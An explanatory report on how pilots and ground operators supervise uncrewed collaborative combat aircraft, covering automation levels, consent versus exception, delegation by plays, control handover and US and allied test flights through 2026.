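# Human Supervision of Autonomous Military Aircraft in Contested Airspace

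## What does it mean to supervise a combat aircraft?

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed combat aircraft that works with crewed aircraft under a human's direction. The US Air Force uses the same name for the programme under which it ordered two models into production in June 2026, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. A person gives the aircraft a task, monitors its progress and intervenes if something has to change, while the aircraft flies itself and carries out the task. Engineers call this supervisory control.

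Power station operators have long supervised automated systems, and so have airline pilots for much of a long flight. Air forces now want one person to supervise several armed jets at once in battle, while an enemy tries to cut the connection.

### Cockpit, satellite, task list

The pilot of an F-16 fighter moves a stick and a throttle and feels the result at once. Computers sit between the stick and the control surfaces, so even here a machine does part of the flying. But the pilot sees the sky and the radar picture directly and doesn't need a radio link to control the aircraft. If an enemy jams the radio, the pilot can no longer talk to anyone but can still fly and fight.

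The MQ-9 Reaper is a propeller-driven drone that the US Air Force has flown in combat since 2007. Its pilot and sensor operator sit side by side in a control station on the ground, which may be on another continent. A separate crew near the runway has traditionally handled take-off and landing over a direct radio link, with the mission crew controlling the aircraft by satellite in between. The mission crew sends commands to the aircraft and receives video and instrument readings. The autopilot can hold a heading and an altitude, but the crew decides where the aircraft goes, where its camera points and when it fires, so each Reaper on a mission occupies at least two people. If the satellite connection fails, the autopilot can fly a stored route, but the mission crew can't control the aircraft.

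With a CCA, the person hands over all of the flying. At a panel reported by Aerospace America (2026), Lt. Col. Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters, explained that CCAs respond to intent-based commands. These state a task and its limits, such as "patrol this box", "intercept that contact" or "stay south of this line", and leave the manoeuvres to the aircraft. One operator can then manage several aircraft. Tyler Gavin, an Anduril engineer on the same panel, said the company had avoided "putting a stick and throttle in a box" and treating its jet as one more remotely piloted aircraft. So far, pilots have usually controlled CCAs from their own cockpits with a touchscreen tablet.

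Supervising a CCA differs from piloting a Reaper in how much the person and the aircraft need to communicate. A Reaper crew depends on a steady stream of video and commands, while a CCA's supervisor can in principle get by with short, occasional messages. Distance has little to do with this difference, even though a fighter pilot may be a few kilometres from the CCA and a Reaper crew ten thousand kilometres from the Reaper. The boundary is a bit blurry, since a Reaper pilot who lets the autopilot circle a town for six hours is mostly supervising too. But that pilot can take over the flying at any moment, which the CCA's supervisor generally can't do.

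### Who makes which decision

Two kinds of software take over work from the pilot. Flight autonomy keeps an aircraft flying safely along a commanded path. It holds speed and height, prevents stalls and brings the jet back to the runway. Mission autonomy chooses tactical actions, such as where to search for an enemy fighter or from which side to intercept it. On one of Anduril's test flights in February 2026, flight autonomy took the jet to the test area. Hivemind, a mission autonomy program from Shield AI, then took over and flew a set of test tasks. Anduril's own mission software flew the same tasks later in the sortie.

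The companies were demonstrating compatibility, but that compatibility can complicate supervision. Two CCAs that look identical on the ramp may carry different mission software, and a pilot who has learned how one program handles an intercept can't assume the other will handle it the same way.

Military writers separately describe how much control the human keeps over a given action by the person's position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens. For example, a CCA that detects what looks like a hostile fighter must get the pilot's approval before firing a missile. Maj. Trent McMullen, who leads flight tests of this kind at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, told the same panel that the teams there require their software to request permission even for simulated shots. A human on the loop can stop an action that will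 otherwise go ahead. The CCA might report that it is turning to jam a radar, then turn unless the pilot objects. A human out of the loop has no part in the action after activation, as when a commander sends a CCA into an area with orders to attack any radar of a certain type and hears nothing more until it returns.

These positions apply to individual actions, and a single aircraft can combine all of them. A CCA might avoid a collision with no human involvement, change its route unless the pilot objects, and fire only with the pilot's approval. Calling a whole aircraft "on the loop" is therefore an incomplete description. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy and industry push carrier-based unmanned combat aircrafts toward deployment* describes F-35 pilots in a Navy simulator as "on the loop" while they controlled several CCAs from tablets, in missions that included missile launches. The label alone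 doesn't establish whether a missile could have been launched without a pilot's approval.

A veto also has to reach the aircraft in time. If the pilot sees the warning too late to object, or the objection arrives after the missile has left, the pilot is formally on the loop but can't prevent the launch.

### The possible supervisors

*Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States plans for F-22 Raptor pilots to be the first airborne controllers of CCAs, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47. The F-22 and F-35 have one seat, so the person supervising the CCAs must also fly the fighter, work its sensors and try to stay alive.

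A crew member in a larger aircraft has more room and doesn't have to fly it. In a 2025 trial, an operator aboard an Australian E-7A Wedgetail, an airliner-sized radar aircraft, directed two uncrewed MQ-28 jets. But large radar aircraft are valuable targets and tend to stay well back from the fighting, which lengthens the radio link to the CCA.

The supervisor can also sit on the ground. In August 2026 the Air Force tested portable command posts from five companies in Springfield, Ohio, under conditions meant to resemble a wartime deployment, according to Air Force Materiel Command. A ground operator can give the CCA full attention but will usually have the longest and most exposed connection to it. Supervisors need not keep the same aircraft for a whole mission. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps are coordinating their control systems so that operators from one service can pass a CCA to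 another in flight, which means pilots must also keep track of who controls each aircraft.

### Why air forces want them

The American case for collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) starts with the size of the fleet. In *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, Penney (2022) argued that decades of buying fewer and better aircraft had left the US Air Force too small to fight a war with China. CCAs in quantity would add weapons and sensors, give commanders a reserve, and give an enemy's air defences more to deal with. Losses would also be easier to bear because no pilot would be aboard. Penney, a former F-16 pilot, wrote this for the Mitchell Institute, which belongs to an association that promotes the Air Force, so the diagnosis is hardly disinterested. But Penney also said bluntly that the technology was unproven and that the Air Force had neglected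 how people would work with it.

Cost is the other half of the argument, but it is less clear-cut. The Air Force has aimed for about a third of the price of an F-35, or roughly $30 million per aircraft. The actual price is classified; Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase, said only that the programme was meeting or beating that goal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Getting three aircraft for the price of one F-35 is a real saving, but no commander will sacrifice a $30 million jet as casually as a small quadcopter. The price gives air forces a reason to want these aircraft back, and so to have somebody watching them.

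Contested airspace is airspace where an enemy can shoot at aircraft and interfere with their communications and navigation. It is the main reason an air force doesn't build fast jets and fly them remotely, as it flies Reapers, even though this could in theory give it enough aircraft and spare its pilots. Reapers circled over Afghanistan for hours because the Taliban could do little to shoot them down or interfere with their signals. They have done badly against better-armed opponents. Houthi forces in Yemen, for example, shot down seven in about six weeks in the spring of 2025.

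A faster and stealthier drone would be harder to hit, but a remote crew would still depend on its datalink, the radio connection that carries orders to an aircraft and reports back from it. An enemy can jam the link. Satellite links also add a delay, which hardly matters for a slowly circling Reaper but matters a great deal in a turning fight. An aircraft that constantly transmits video also gives the enemy a signal to detect. Remote control would also take too many people, since a few hundred jets in the air, each flown remotely by a pilot and a sensor operator, would need more crew than the same number of single-seat fighters. Sending short orders to an aircraft that flies itself eases all of these problems, though the orders still have to get through. Penney's recommendations included sturdier connections and plans for what a CCA should do without communications.

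### Where the programmes stand in December 2026

The US Air Force has moved quickly from prototype to production. Anduril's prototype first flew in October 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*, and the production contracts of 17 June 2026 cover at least 150 aircraft from the two companies by the end of the decade. In September, Secretary of the Air Force Troy Meink officially named the two types the FQ-42A Vengeance and FQ-44A Fury. He also set a larger goal of at least 500 in service by 2032, flying "many of the same missions that we do with manned fighters today", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). The long-term aim is a fleet of about 1,000.

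By those figures, if the Air Force has about 150 aircraft at the end of the decade, it will need another 350 within two or three years. That rate is possible, since Anduril has sized its Ohio factory for up to 150 a year and General Atomics has its own production line, but neither company has yet built aircraft that fast. Testing was also set back when a General Atomics prototype crashed shortly after take-off in California in April 2026. The type stayed on the ground for about six weeks until the company had a software fix.

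The mission autonomy software is on a later schedule than the airframes. The Air Force buys it under separate contracts so that any approved program can run on any of the aircraft. Six companies may compete, and three of them (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) have production money so far. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the service plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It has therefore ordered the jets about a year before it will know whose software will make most of their tactical choices. A supplier gets its whole licence fee only if the software suits the people who have to use it, which gives pilots some leverage. Trevithick, writing on 2 December, put the first CCAs' entry into service around the end of the decade.

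The Navy is years behind. It has rehearsed coordination between uncrewed aircraft using target drones as stand-ins, most recently in December 2025 (NAVAIR, *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft*, 2026). On 31 August 2026 it asked industry for ideas for two prototypes that can operate from aircraft carriers, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy kicks off search for first increment of CCA drones*. The first would fly within two years of a contract. The Navy wants a bigger aircraft than the Air Force's, able to carry four weapons of up to 2,500 pounds each, at a target price of about $30 million. Two years earlier, Navy officials had mentioned $15 million. In *Navy Sounds Like It Now Wants The Air Combat Drone*, Newdick and Rogoway (2026) interpret the requirements as describing an aircraft that will not need continuous supervision from a crewed aircraft,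 which stretches the idea of a "collaborative" aircraft quite far.

The Marine Corps has chosen the MQ-58 Valkyrie, a smaller jet made by Kratos, to fly with its F-35s, at first mainly for electronic warfare. In January 2026 it awarded Northrop Grumman and Kratos $231.5 million for the work, and it is also evaluating the General Atomics jet, according to Navy Times' *US Marine Corps advances plans for drone wingman* (2026). The Marines expect their first prototypes in the summer of 2029, according to Newdick's *First USMC MQ-58 Valkyrie CCA Drones To Arrive In 2029* (2026), and their programme manager said there is "no set solution" yet for how the drones will work with crewed jets.

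Other countries have aircraft of this general kind:

- Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed there with the Australian air force, destroyed a target drone with a missile in December 2025, and in July 2026 the US Air Force took F-15EX fighters to Japan partly to test teaming with one, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* news page.
- Turkey's Kızılelma, a jet from the drone maker Baykar, shot down a target aircraft with a radar-guided missile in November 2025.
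- China's GJ-11 Sharp Sword is a stealthy flying wing with a version for ships, and Newdick and Rogoway call it "very mature".
- Russia's S-70 Okhotnik, a heavy drone meant to accompany the Su-57 fighter, first flew in 2019, and Russia lost one over Ukraine in October 2024.
- In Europe, the German company Helsing unveiled a design called the CA-1 Europa in September 2025, with a first flight planned for 2027, and the Netherlands agreed in April 2026 to acquire American prototypes, as Air Combat Command's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* news page records.

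### The difficulty with supervision

Penney recounts that in the 1960s the engineers who designed the F-4 fighter worried that its pilot could not fly the aircraft, work the radar and fire the missiles all at once, so they added a second cockpit for someone to run the sensors and weapons. Better displays and computers later allowed the Air Force to return to one seat with the F-15. With CCAs, the pilot in that seat now has other aircraft to supervise as well. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that the service risks "drowning people in the data once we get it all connected".

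The information overload Cropsey described occurs when the connections work. In contested airspace they may fail, leaving the supervisor with too little information. Suppose a pilot has sent two CCAs ahead to look for enemy fighters and the enemy starts jamming. The CCAs now have to make more decisions on their own, while the pilot sees positions that are a minute old, has no sure way to call the aircraft back, and is probably also under attack. Jamming therefore increases the need for autonomy and makes it harder to supervise. More capable autonomy would let the CCAs continue the mission, but it would also widen the range of things they might do while nobody can see them.

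## How is authority divided between pilot and aircraft?

A pilot who may lose contact with an aircraft must decide in advance which actions it can take without approval. These permissions differ from one action to the next, so a single setting for the whole aircraft is not enough. Engineers have tried to define such divisions of authority since the 1970s, mostly for machines unrelated to air combat, and the CCA programmes draw on several of their schemes at once.

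### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew up a ten-level scale of automation while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the person.

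The scale works well for a single decision but poorly for a machine that makes many. A CCA might rate a 7 for steering its radar and a 5 for firing its missiles, and the average would be meaningless. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. In a CCA, acquisition would cover pointing the radar, and analysis would cover merging the radar returns into a track and estimating the aircraft's type. Decision selection would be choosing to intercept from the north, and implementation would be flying the intercept. A designer chooses a degree of automation for each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic.

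That separation helps explain the U.S. Air Force's statements about its first missile shot from a CCA, in July 2026. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same announcement, Gen. Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's largest weapons programmes, said that CCAs can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are consistent under the four-function division, because the person selects the decision and the aircraft implements it, although they look contradictory on a single scale of autonomy.

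Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose each degree of automation by its effect on the people involved, including their workload, their grasp of the situation and whether their skills would fade. Designers would then weigh how reliable the automation was and how much harm a wrong action could do. By that last test, collision avoidance is one of the aircraft's best candidates for full automation and firing a missile is about the worst.

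The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, wanted to drop levels of autonomy entirely. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the board argued that levels drew attention to the computer rather than to how the computer and its operators work together. Levels also suggested that a vehicle stays at one grade, although it may hand some functions to its operator and take over others several times in a mission. The board feared that programme offices would buy "level 6" instead of a useful capability. It proposed that designers ask which decisions to give to people and which to machines at each rank of command, in each phase of the mission, and what they give up with each choice.

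Part of this objection doesn't apply to Parasuraman and colleagues, who had abandoned the single grade twelve years earlier. The point about shifting control is harder to answer with a fixed table of functions, but researchers had been working on that too. *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) traces the history of adaptive automation, in which the machine's share of the work changes during the task, for instance when measurements suggest that the operator is overloaded.

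Some evidence also supports using levels. Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation generally improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed, with the sharpest change where the machine moved from presenting information to choosing actions. If that holds in general, specifying the degree of automation helps predict how operators will perform. Researchers dispute whether it holds outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, agree with the engineer David Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want research to move away from artificial tasks. Nobody has settled the matter for fighter pilots. Levels are still useful shorthand for a single decision, such as "level 5 for weapons release", but calling a whole aircraft "level 5" isn't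 a clear requirement.

### Consent, exception and plays

In aviation, level 5 is called management by consent, in which the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. Level 6 is called management by exception, in which the machine acts after a set time unless the human objects. The two can look nearly identical on a screen, since both show a proposed action and a button. They often produce the same result when the pilot is attentive and the radio works.

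Management by consent and management by exception differ when the pilot doesn't answer. If the pilot is busy dodging a missile or the enemy jams the datalink, an aircraft that needs consent stops at its next decision, while one that acts unless the pilot objects carries on. Choosing between them therefore means choosing which mistake to accept. A CCA working by consent may be lost needlessly because nobody approved its turn away from a radar, while one working by exception may kill the wrong people because nobody objected to its firing.

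Exception also gives the pilot less time than it appears to. Suppose the aircraft sends a warning and will act in ten seconds, and each message takes two seconds to arrive. The pilot has six seconds to notice the warning, understand it and object. With three aircraft, the countdowns may overlap. Consent has no countdown, but every decision has to wait for one busy person. In a survey published in 2000, Olson and Sarter found that airline pilots generally preferred consent but would accept exception for less critical tasks when they were short of time. That seems sensible for military aircraft too.

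In both arrangements, the machine raises one action at a time. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) proposes instead that a supervisor should delegate to machines as a coach delegates to a team, using a playbook. Everyone on the team knows what a named play involves, so the coach can call it in a word or two, or change part of it ("the usual, but stay on the left") without describing the rest.

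In software, a play is a task broken down into smaller tasks, with several permitted ways of doing each. "Intercept" might include moving to a position, acquiring the target with radar and closing to missile range. The pilot can specify the altitude, the side of approach and when the radar comes on, or, if time is short, just call the play and let the software fill in everything else. The software can warn the pilot if the limits make the task impossible. The human decides how much to delegate each time. This is an important difference from adaptive automation, where the machine makes the adjustment and may leave the supervisor unsure who is doing what.

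Miller and Parasuraman described delegation as a three-way trade-off between the competence of the whole system, the human's workload and the machine's unpredictability. To get more done without more work, the supervisor has to leave more choices to the machine, and therefore knows less about exactly what it will do. A pilot who orders only "intercept", for example, should not be surprised if the CCA goes round the south side. Better software can raise the system's competence, but it won't remove the trade-off. In laboratory experiments with RoboFlag, a capture-the-flag game, people supervising simulated robots did better when they could combine automated plays with direct steering than when they had only one of the two. RoboFlag is very different from air combat, but the results suggest that removing the detailed controls entirely would be a mistake.

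The order "patrol this box" is a play in this sense, and CCA developers also use the word. At a panel recorded in AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Col. Timothy Helfrich said that pilots the Air Force brought in to help design the control screen at first wanted all the information and control over "every minute thing". After watching the software perform a task hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and started giving orders as plays. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reports that Michael Atwood of General Atomics, who had tried detailed control from a jet using a tablet, found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone run its weapons and think about another aircraft.

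Helfrich's account comes from the person selling the programme, and pilots who stop looking at details may be justifiably confident or may be complacent. But the account matches Miller and Parasuraman's expectation that pilots would delegate more as a play became familiar, and would need a way to return to detailed control when it did something unexpected.

### One intercept, step by step

Suppose a pilot in an F-22 has one CCA about 60 kilometres ahead. An unknown aircraft is reportedly coming from the north, and the pilot wants the CCA to deal with it. The table shows who decides what if the pilot runs the whole intercept by consent, by exception, or by calling a play that reserves the shot for the pilot.

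| Step | By consent | By exception | By a play that reserves the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The pilot names the task. The aircraft proposes a plan and waits. | The pilot names the task. The aircraft starts its plan unless the pilot objects. | The pilot calls "intercept" and adds limits, such as a southern boundary. |
| Search | The aircraft proposes a search pattern. The pilot accepts it. | The aircraft begins its pattern after the countdown. | The aircraft chooses the pattern, within the limits. |
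| Track | The aircraft suggests which contact to follow. The pilot picks. | The aircraft picks. The pilot can switch it to another. | The aircraft picks, using the description in the order. |
| Identify | The aircraft offers an identification. The pilot declares the contact hostile or not. | The aircraft's identification stands unless the pilot rejects it. | The aircraft offers an identification. The pilot declares. |
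| Request to fire | The aircraft asks. | The aircraft announces that it will fire. | The aircraft asks. |
| Approve | The pilot must say yes. | Silence counts as yes. | The pilot must say yes. |
| Fire | The aircraft runs the launch sequence. | The aircraft runs the launch sequence. | The aircraft runs the launch sequence. |
| Report | The aircraft reports. The pilot decides whether to attack again. | The aircraft reports and attacks again unless the pilot objects. | The aircraft reports and does what the play prescribes next. |

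With the play, the pilot makes three decisions: to give the order, to declare the contact hostile, and to shoot. If the aircraft needs the pilot's consent at every step, the pilot has to make at least six decisions, several of them trivial, and the target may have moved on by the time the pilot approves a search pattern. If the aircraft works by exception at every step, acting unless the pilot objects, the pilot only has to give the order, but nobody in the US programmes proposes to use this arrangement for weapons.

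American practice is closest to the last column. Lt. Col. Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command told the panel reported by Aerospace America that autonomy can help identify threats and recommend engagements, while operators confirm that the target is hostile and authorise the release. Borger attributed this to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, although the directive's wording is less restrictive than the practice he described. The Eglin teams apply their rule about simulated shots to all their flying software, from hand-written rules to programs that learn tactics by trial and error in simulation (deep reinforcement learning).

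Requiring permission to fire simulated missiles lets the teams find out how the request works in a cockpit. The pilot has to see it, understand which contact it refers to and answer while that contact is still in range. A program trained to win simulated fights may also learn tactics that depend on firing at the best moment. If the pilot's answer usually comes five seconds later, those tactics may be wrong, and the engineers should find that out before the aircraft carries real missiles.

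The pilot's approval is also only as reliable as the identification it is based on. If an F-22 pilot 60 kilometres behind the CCA has the same contact on the fighter's own radar, the pilot can compare the two. Otherwise the pilot can judge only the label and symbol the CCA has sent, so the machine's analysis has shaped the decision before the request arrives. In the scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, the decision is still manual, but it depends on two functions that are almost fully automatic.

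A pilot's approval to fire can become outdated if, for example, the target turns and an airliner or a friendly fighter crosses behind it. White's "pilot-defined parameters" presumably deal with such cases by limiting permission to one track, one area or a few seconds, but White didn't list them. These limits affect how much of the decision stays with the pilot. A pilot who permits fire at one target within the next ten seconds is still in charge of the shot in any ordinary sense, but one who permits fire at anything hostile in an area for the next half hour leaves most of the decision to the aircraft.

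### Passing control from one supervisor to another

Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force unit that experiments with CCAs, told the same AFA panel that no single operator will manage a CCA throughout a sortie, and that "potentially dozens of different people" may interact with it. A ground operator might supervise the take-off and the flight to a meeting point, an F-22 pilot might take over for the fight, and control might pass to a Navy aircraft when the F-22 runs short of fuel.

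NATO has dealt with a version of this problem for years. Its standard STANAG 4586 lets one unit's control station work with another unit's drone, and it defines five levels of interoperability according to how much the borrower can do:

1. receive the drone's data indirectly, through somebody else's system
2. receive the data directly from the drone
3. control the sensors or other payload
4. control the aircraft as well, except for launch and recovery
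5. control everything, including launch and recovery

NATO's levels are easy to confuse with Sheridan and Verplank's, but a higher level on NATO's scale gives the person more control, while a higher level on theirs gives the person less. An F-22 pilot who takes over a CCA in mid-air would be at about NATO level 4. NATO's levels also specify which human may command which part of the drone, rather than how much the drone decides for itself.

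The third edition of NATO's STANAG 4586 includes messages for weapons as well as cameras and radars, so the borrower's authority can in principle extend to all three. But NATO warns that compliance alone "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability", because the standard covers neither the operators' proficiency nor the procedures for sharing a drone. Two control stations can exchange every message correctly while the new supervisor does not know how the aircraft usually behaves. The U.S. Army has built its own drone profiles on the standard and has since expanded their handover process so that one station can handle several aircraft at once.

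In the standard's message scheme, a station requests an aircraft or one of its payloads at a given level, and the aircraft's side replies with the level it grants. This exchange transfers the right to command, but for a safe handover of a CCA, the new supervisor must also receive the aircraft's position, fuel, weapons and faults, the task in progress and its limits, and what the aircraft will do if it loses contact. The old and new supervisors must also agree on the moment of transfer, or for a few seconds both or neither will be in command.

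Pending decisions make handover awkward. For example, a ground operator might approve a shot at one contact and then hand the CCA to the F-22 pilot before the aircraft fires. If the approval still stands, the F-22 pilot becomes responsible for a launch that somebody else authorised. Cancelling all approvals at handover avoids this but may mean losing the chance to fire. Either rule could work, provided both supervisors know which one the aircraft follows.

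A much simpler handover led to a crash in 2006. US Customs and Border Protection was flying a Predator B, the unarmed civil relative of the Reaper, near Nogales, Arizona, when the pilot's console locked up. The pilot switched control to the console next to it, where a lever that had been adjusting the camera now controlled the engine's fuel supply. The lever was in the cut-off position, so the engine stopped and the aircraft crashed. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the pilot's failure to follow the checklist, which required matching the two consoles' controls before switching. A boundary or standing order left over from the previous supervisor could similarly surprise someone taking over a CCA by tablet.

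Australia has tested a more ambitious division of authority. According to Boeing, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A radar aircraft took off from separate places for a missile test in December 2025. An operator aboard the E-7A took charge of the MQ-28 once it was airborne. The F/A-18F found and tracked the target drone and shared the track with the other two aircraft. The MQ-28 then moved into position, received permission from the E-7A and destroyed the target with an AIM-120 missile. "A pilot with a wingman" is a poor description of this arrangement, because the fighter's crew supplied the information while someone in another aircraft gave the permission.

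The earlier E-7A trial, in June 2025, also included a third, simulated MQ-28. Both events were entirely Australian. None of the American tests described below included a handover between services.

### What has flown

Most public information about these tests comes from the companies and services that ran them, and they seldom publicize poor results. Their accounts are reliable enough on which aircraft flew and what equipment they carried, but rarely cover how many orders the pilot gave, how many the aircraft misinterpreted, or how often someone had to intervene.

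#### Stand-ins for CCAs

The early flights with crewed fighters used the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet drone. On 21 October 2025, over the Nevada Test and Training Range, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 through a mock mission. The tablet worked through GRACE, an add-on computer in the fighter, and both aircraft carried matching L3Harris radios, according to TWZ. General Atomics paid for the flight. Alert 5's *GA-ASI's MQ-20 takes tactical orders from an F-22 pilot* describes the flight as a test of whether the two aircraft could communicate reliably.

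The tasks looked more like supervision in a second flight, at Edwards Air Force Base, California, in February 2026. The F-22 pilot ordered the MQ-20 to manoeuvre, change its waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and engage what General Atomics called an airborne threat. Helfrich told the AFA panel that a recent F-22 demonstration had used the exact control equipment the Air Force intends to field, and that only the drone was a substitute.

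In a test that General Atomics announced on 27 May 2026, a pilot in an F-35 on the ground controlled an airborne MQ-20 drone. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*, the pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to send orders through a satellite in low orbit, telling the drone to manoeuvre and change position. The drone replied to the orders and sent back its location, altitude and velocity. The test is useful evidence that commands can reach a CCA far beyond the horizon, but because the F-35 was not flying, it doesn't show whether a pilot can fly one and supervise a drone at the same time.

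The Navy has tested Shield AI's Hivemind software on the BQM-177A, a small jet that normally imitates incoming missiles for ships' target practice. The first flight with Hivemind, on 5 August 2025, checked basic control and some autonomous behaviour, according to Janes. On 11 December, two of the jets flew together off California under the direction of a simulated F/A-18. They had orders to defend patrol areas, and responded when two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter. A Navy manager told NAVAIR that it was the first time the team had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission out of sight of its remote-control operator. Mixing real drones with virtual fighters is cheap and safe, and it properly tests how the software responds to orders, but a simulated lead aircraft can't show what a pilot pulling hard turns would have noticed or missed.

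Of these tests, Eglin's provides the most information about pilots. The teams there fly the XQ-58, an earlier version of the Marine Corps' MQ-58 Valkyrie. They began with basic navigation and safety checks and went on to one-against-one intercepts beyond visual range. By mid-2026 they had flown a two-against-two scenario in which an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two XQ-58s. Maj. Trent McMullen told the panel reported by Aerospace America that the main purpose was to study workload and awareness in a pilot managing a fighter and several autonomous aircraft. The team developed recommendations on how the cockpit should display the software's current and planned actions. McMullen also said that writing the software had been easier than connecting it to old hardware and datalinks that were not designed for autonomy.

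#### The real aircraft

The two CCA prototypes first flew under mission autonomy in February 2026. General Atomics' YFQ-42A (the Y marks a prototype) used Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software and followed a ground operator's commands for more than four hours (Military Times, 2026). Anduril's YFQ-44A made the flight in which Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice software took turns. Judging by Helfrich's remarks at the AFA panel on 25 February, that flight took place the day before. Gavin's account in Aerospace America puts it in Eglin's airspace, on the Gulf coast of Florida, but Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) places it over the Mojave Desert in California. Shield AI is probably the better source, since its software was flying the aircraft.

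Switching programs in mid-air was possible because both followed the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, an Air Force standard for how mission software connects to an aircraft. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026) notes that the YFQ-42A's Sidekick flight tested the same standard. Anduril said in an announcement carried in ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026) that the two programs completed the same test points, but it didn't compare how they did so. That comparison would be useful to a supervisor, since a pilot may have to learn a separate playbook for each program. Jensen said of the different programs and airframes that "they're not equal", and wants to exploit the strengths of each, which seems reasonable for a planner on the ground but less convenient for the pilot.

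The missile test followed on 10 July, according to the caption of Healy's official photograph, *Test phase* (2026). The YFQ-44A fired a real AIM-120 at a digital target, with no physical aircraft to hit. Earlier flights had tested the aircraft's handling with inert missiles, then the datalink between aircraft and weapon, including whether the aircraft carried out the operator's commands precisely in simulation. The July test showed that a human command could set off a launch and that the aircraft could complete it, but it didn't show a pilot judging an uncertain target.

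Crewed fighters also flew beside both prototypes during the summer, but only in formation. The first real supervision came in early October. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported the first flight of several CCAs together under Hivemind, using tactics for air combat beyond visual range.

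Going from the first flight with mission autonomy to a formation of aircraft using it took nine months, which is quick for military aviation. The October flight showed that a pilot in a single-seat fighter can give a real CCA an intent-based command and have it carried out, but the test involved only one pilot, one CCA and a simulated enemy.

### The April crash

The only published finding on a CCA accident concerns the YFQ-42A that crashed on 6 April 2026. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the loss to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president later told Aviation Week that the fault was in a new high-performance autopilot designed for this prototype.

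An autopilot needs those figures because they determine how strongly the aircraft responds when a control surface moves. If a jet's centre of gravity is further back than the figure in its software, the jet may pitch up more than predicted, and just after take-off there is little height in which to correct the error. General Atomics hasn't published the exact sequence of events, so the aircraft may have been lost another way.

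*YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) points out that the autopilot is part of flight autonomy, not mission autonomy. All the schemes in this section concern who selects an action, and they assume that the aircraft can then fly it. A supervisor who can only order "intercept" or "return to base" cannot save an aircraft whose autopilot is using the wrong weight for the aircraft. Giving the supervisor a control stick would bring back the remote control that CCAs are supposed to do without. Engineers therefore have to establish by testing, before take-off, that the autopilot works correctly.

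Despite the crash, airmen from Jensen's unit, who were neither engineers nor test pilots, flew the other prototype, the YFQ-44A, from Edwards several times that month. They were working mainly on how to deploy and maintain it.

### What nobody has shown yet

None of the published accounts describes a flight under heavy jamming. The F-22 and F-35 tests showed that the links work when nobody is attacking them. Engineers had to establish that first, but it was never the main worry. The officers at the Aerospace America panel acknowledged that an enemy might spoof a CCA's communications. Requiring the aircraft to request permission to fire is therefore a safeguard that also creates a weak point, because an enemy would gain more from faking an approval than from blocking one.

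The tests also involved few aircraft. Each F-22 test paired one pilot with one drone. The Eglin test had two crewed fighters and two XQ-58s, and the E-7A operator supervised two real MQ-28s but had no aircraft to fly. The November formation contained several CCAs, though the published summary doesn't mention a fighter pilot supervising them. Jensen told the AFA panel that the mental burden of managing extra aircraft is "quite high" at present and should fall as the autonomy improves. Flights with four or more CCAs per fighter would be a fair test of that forecast.

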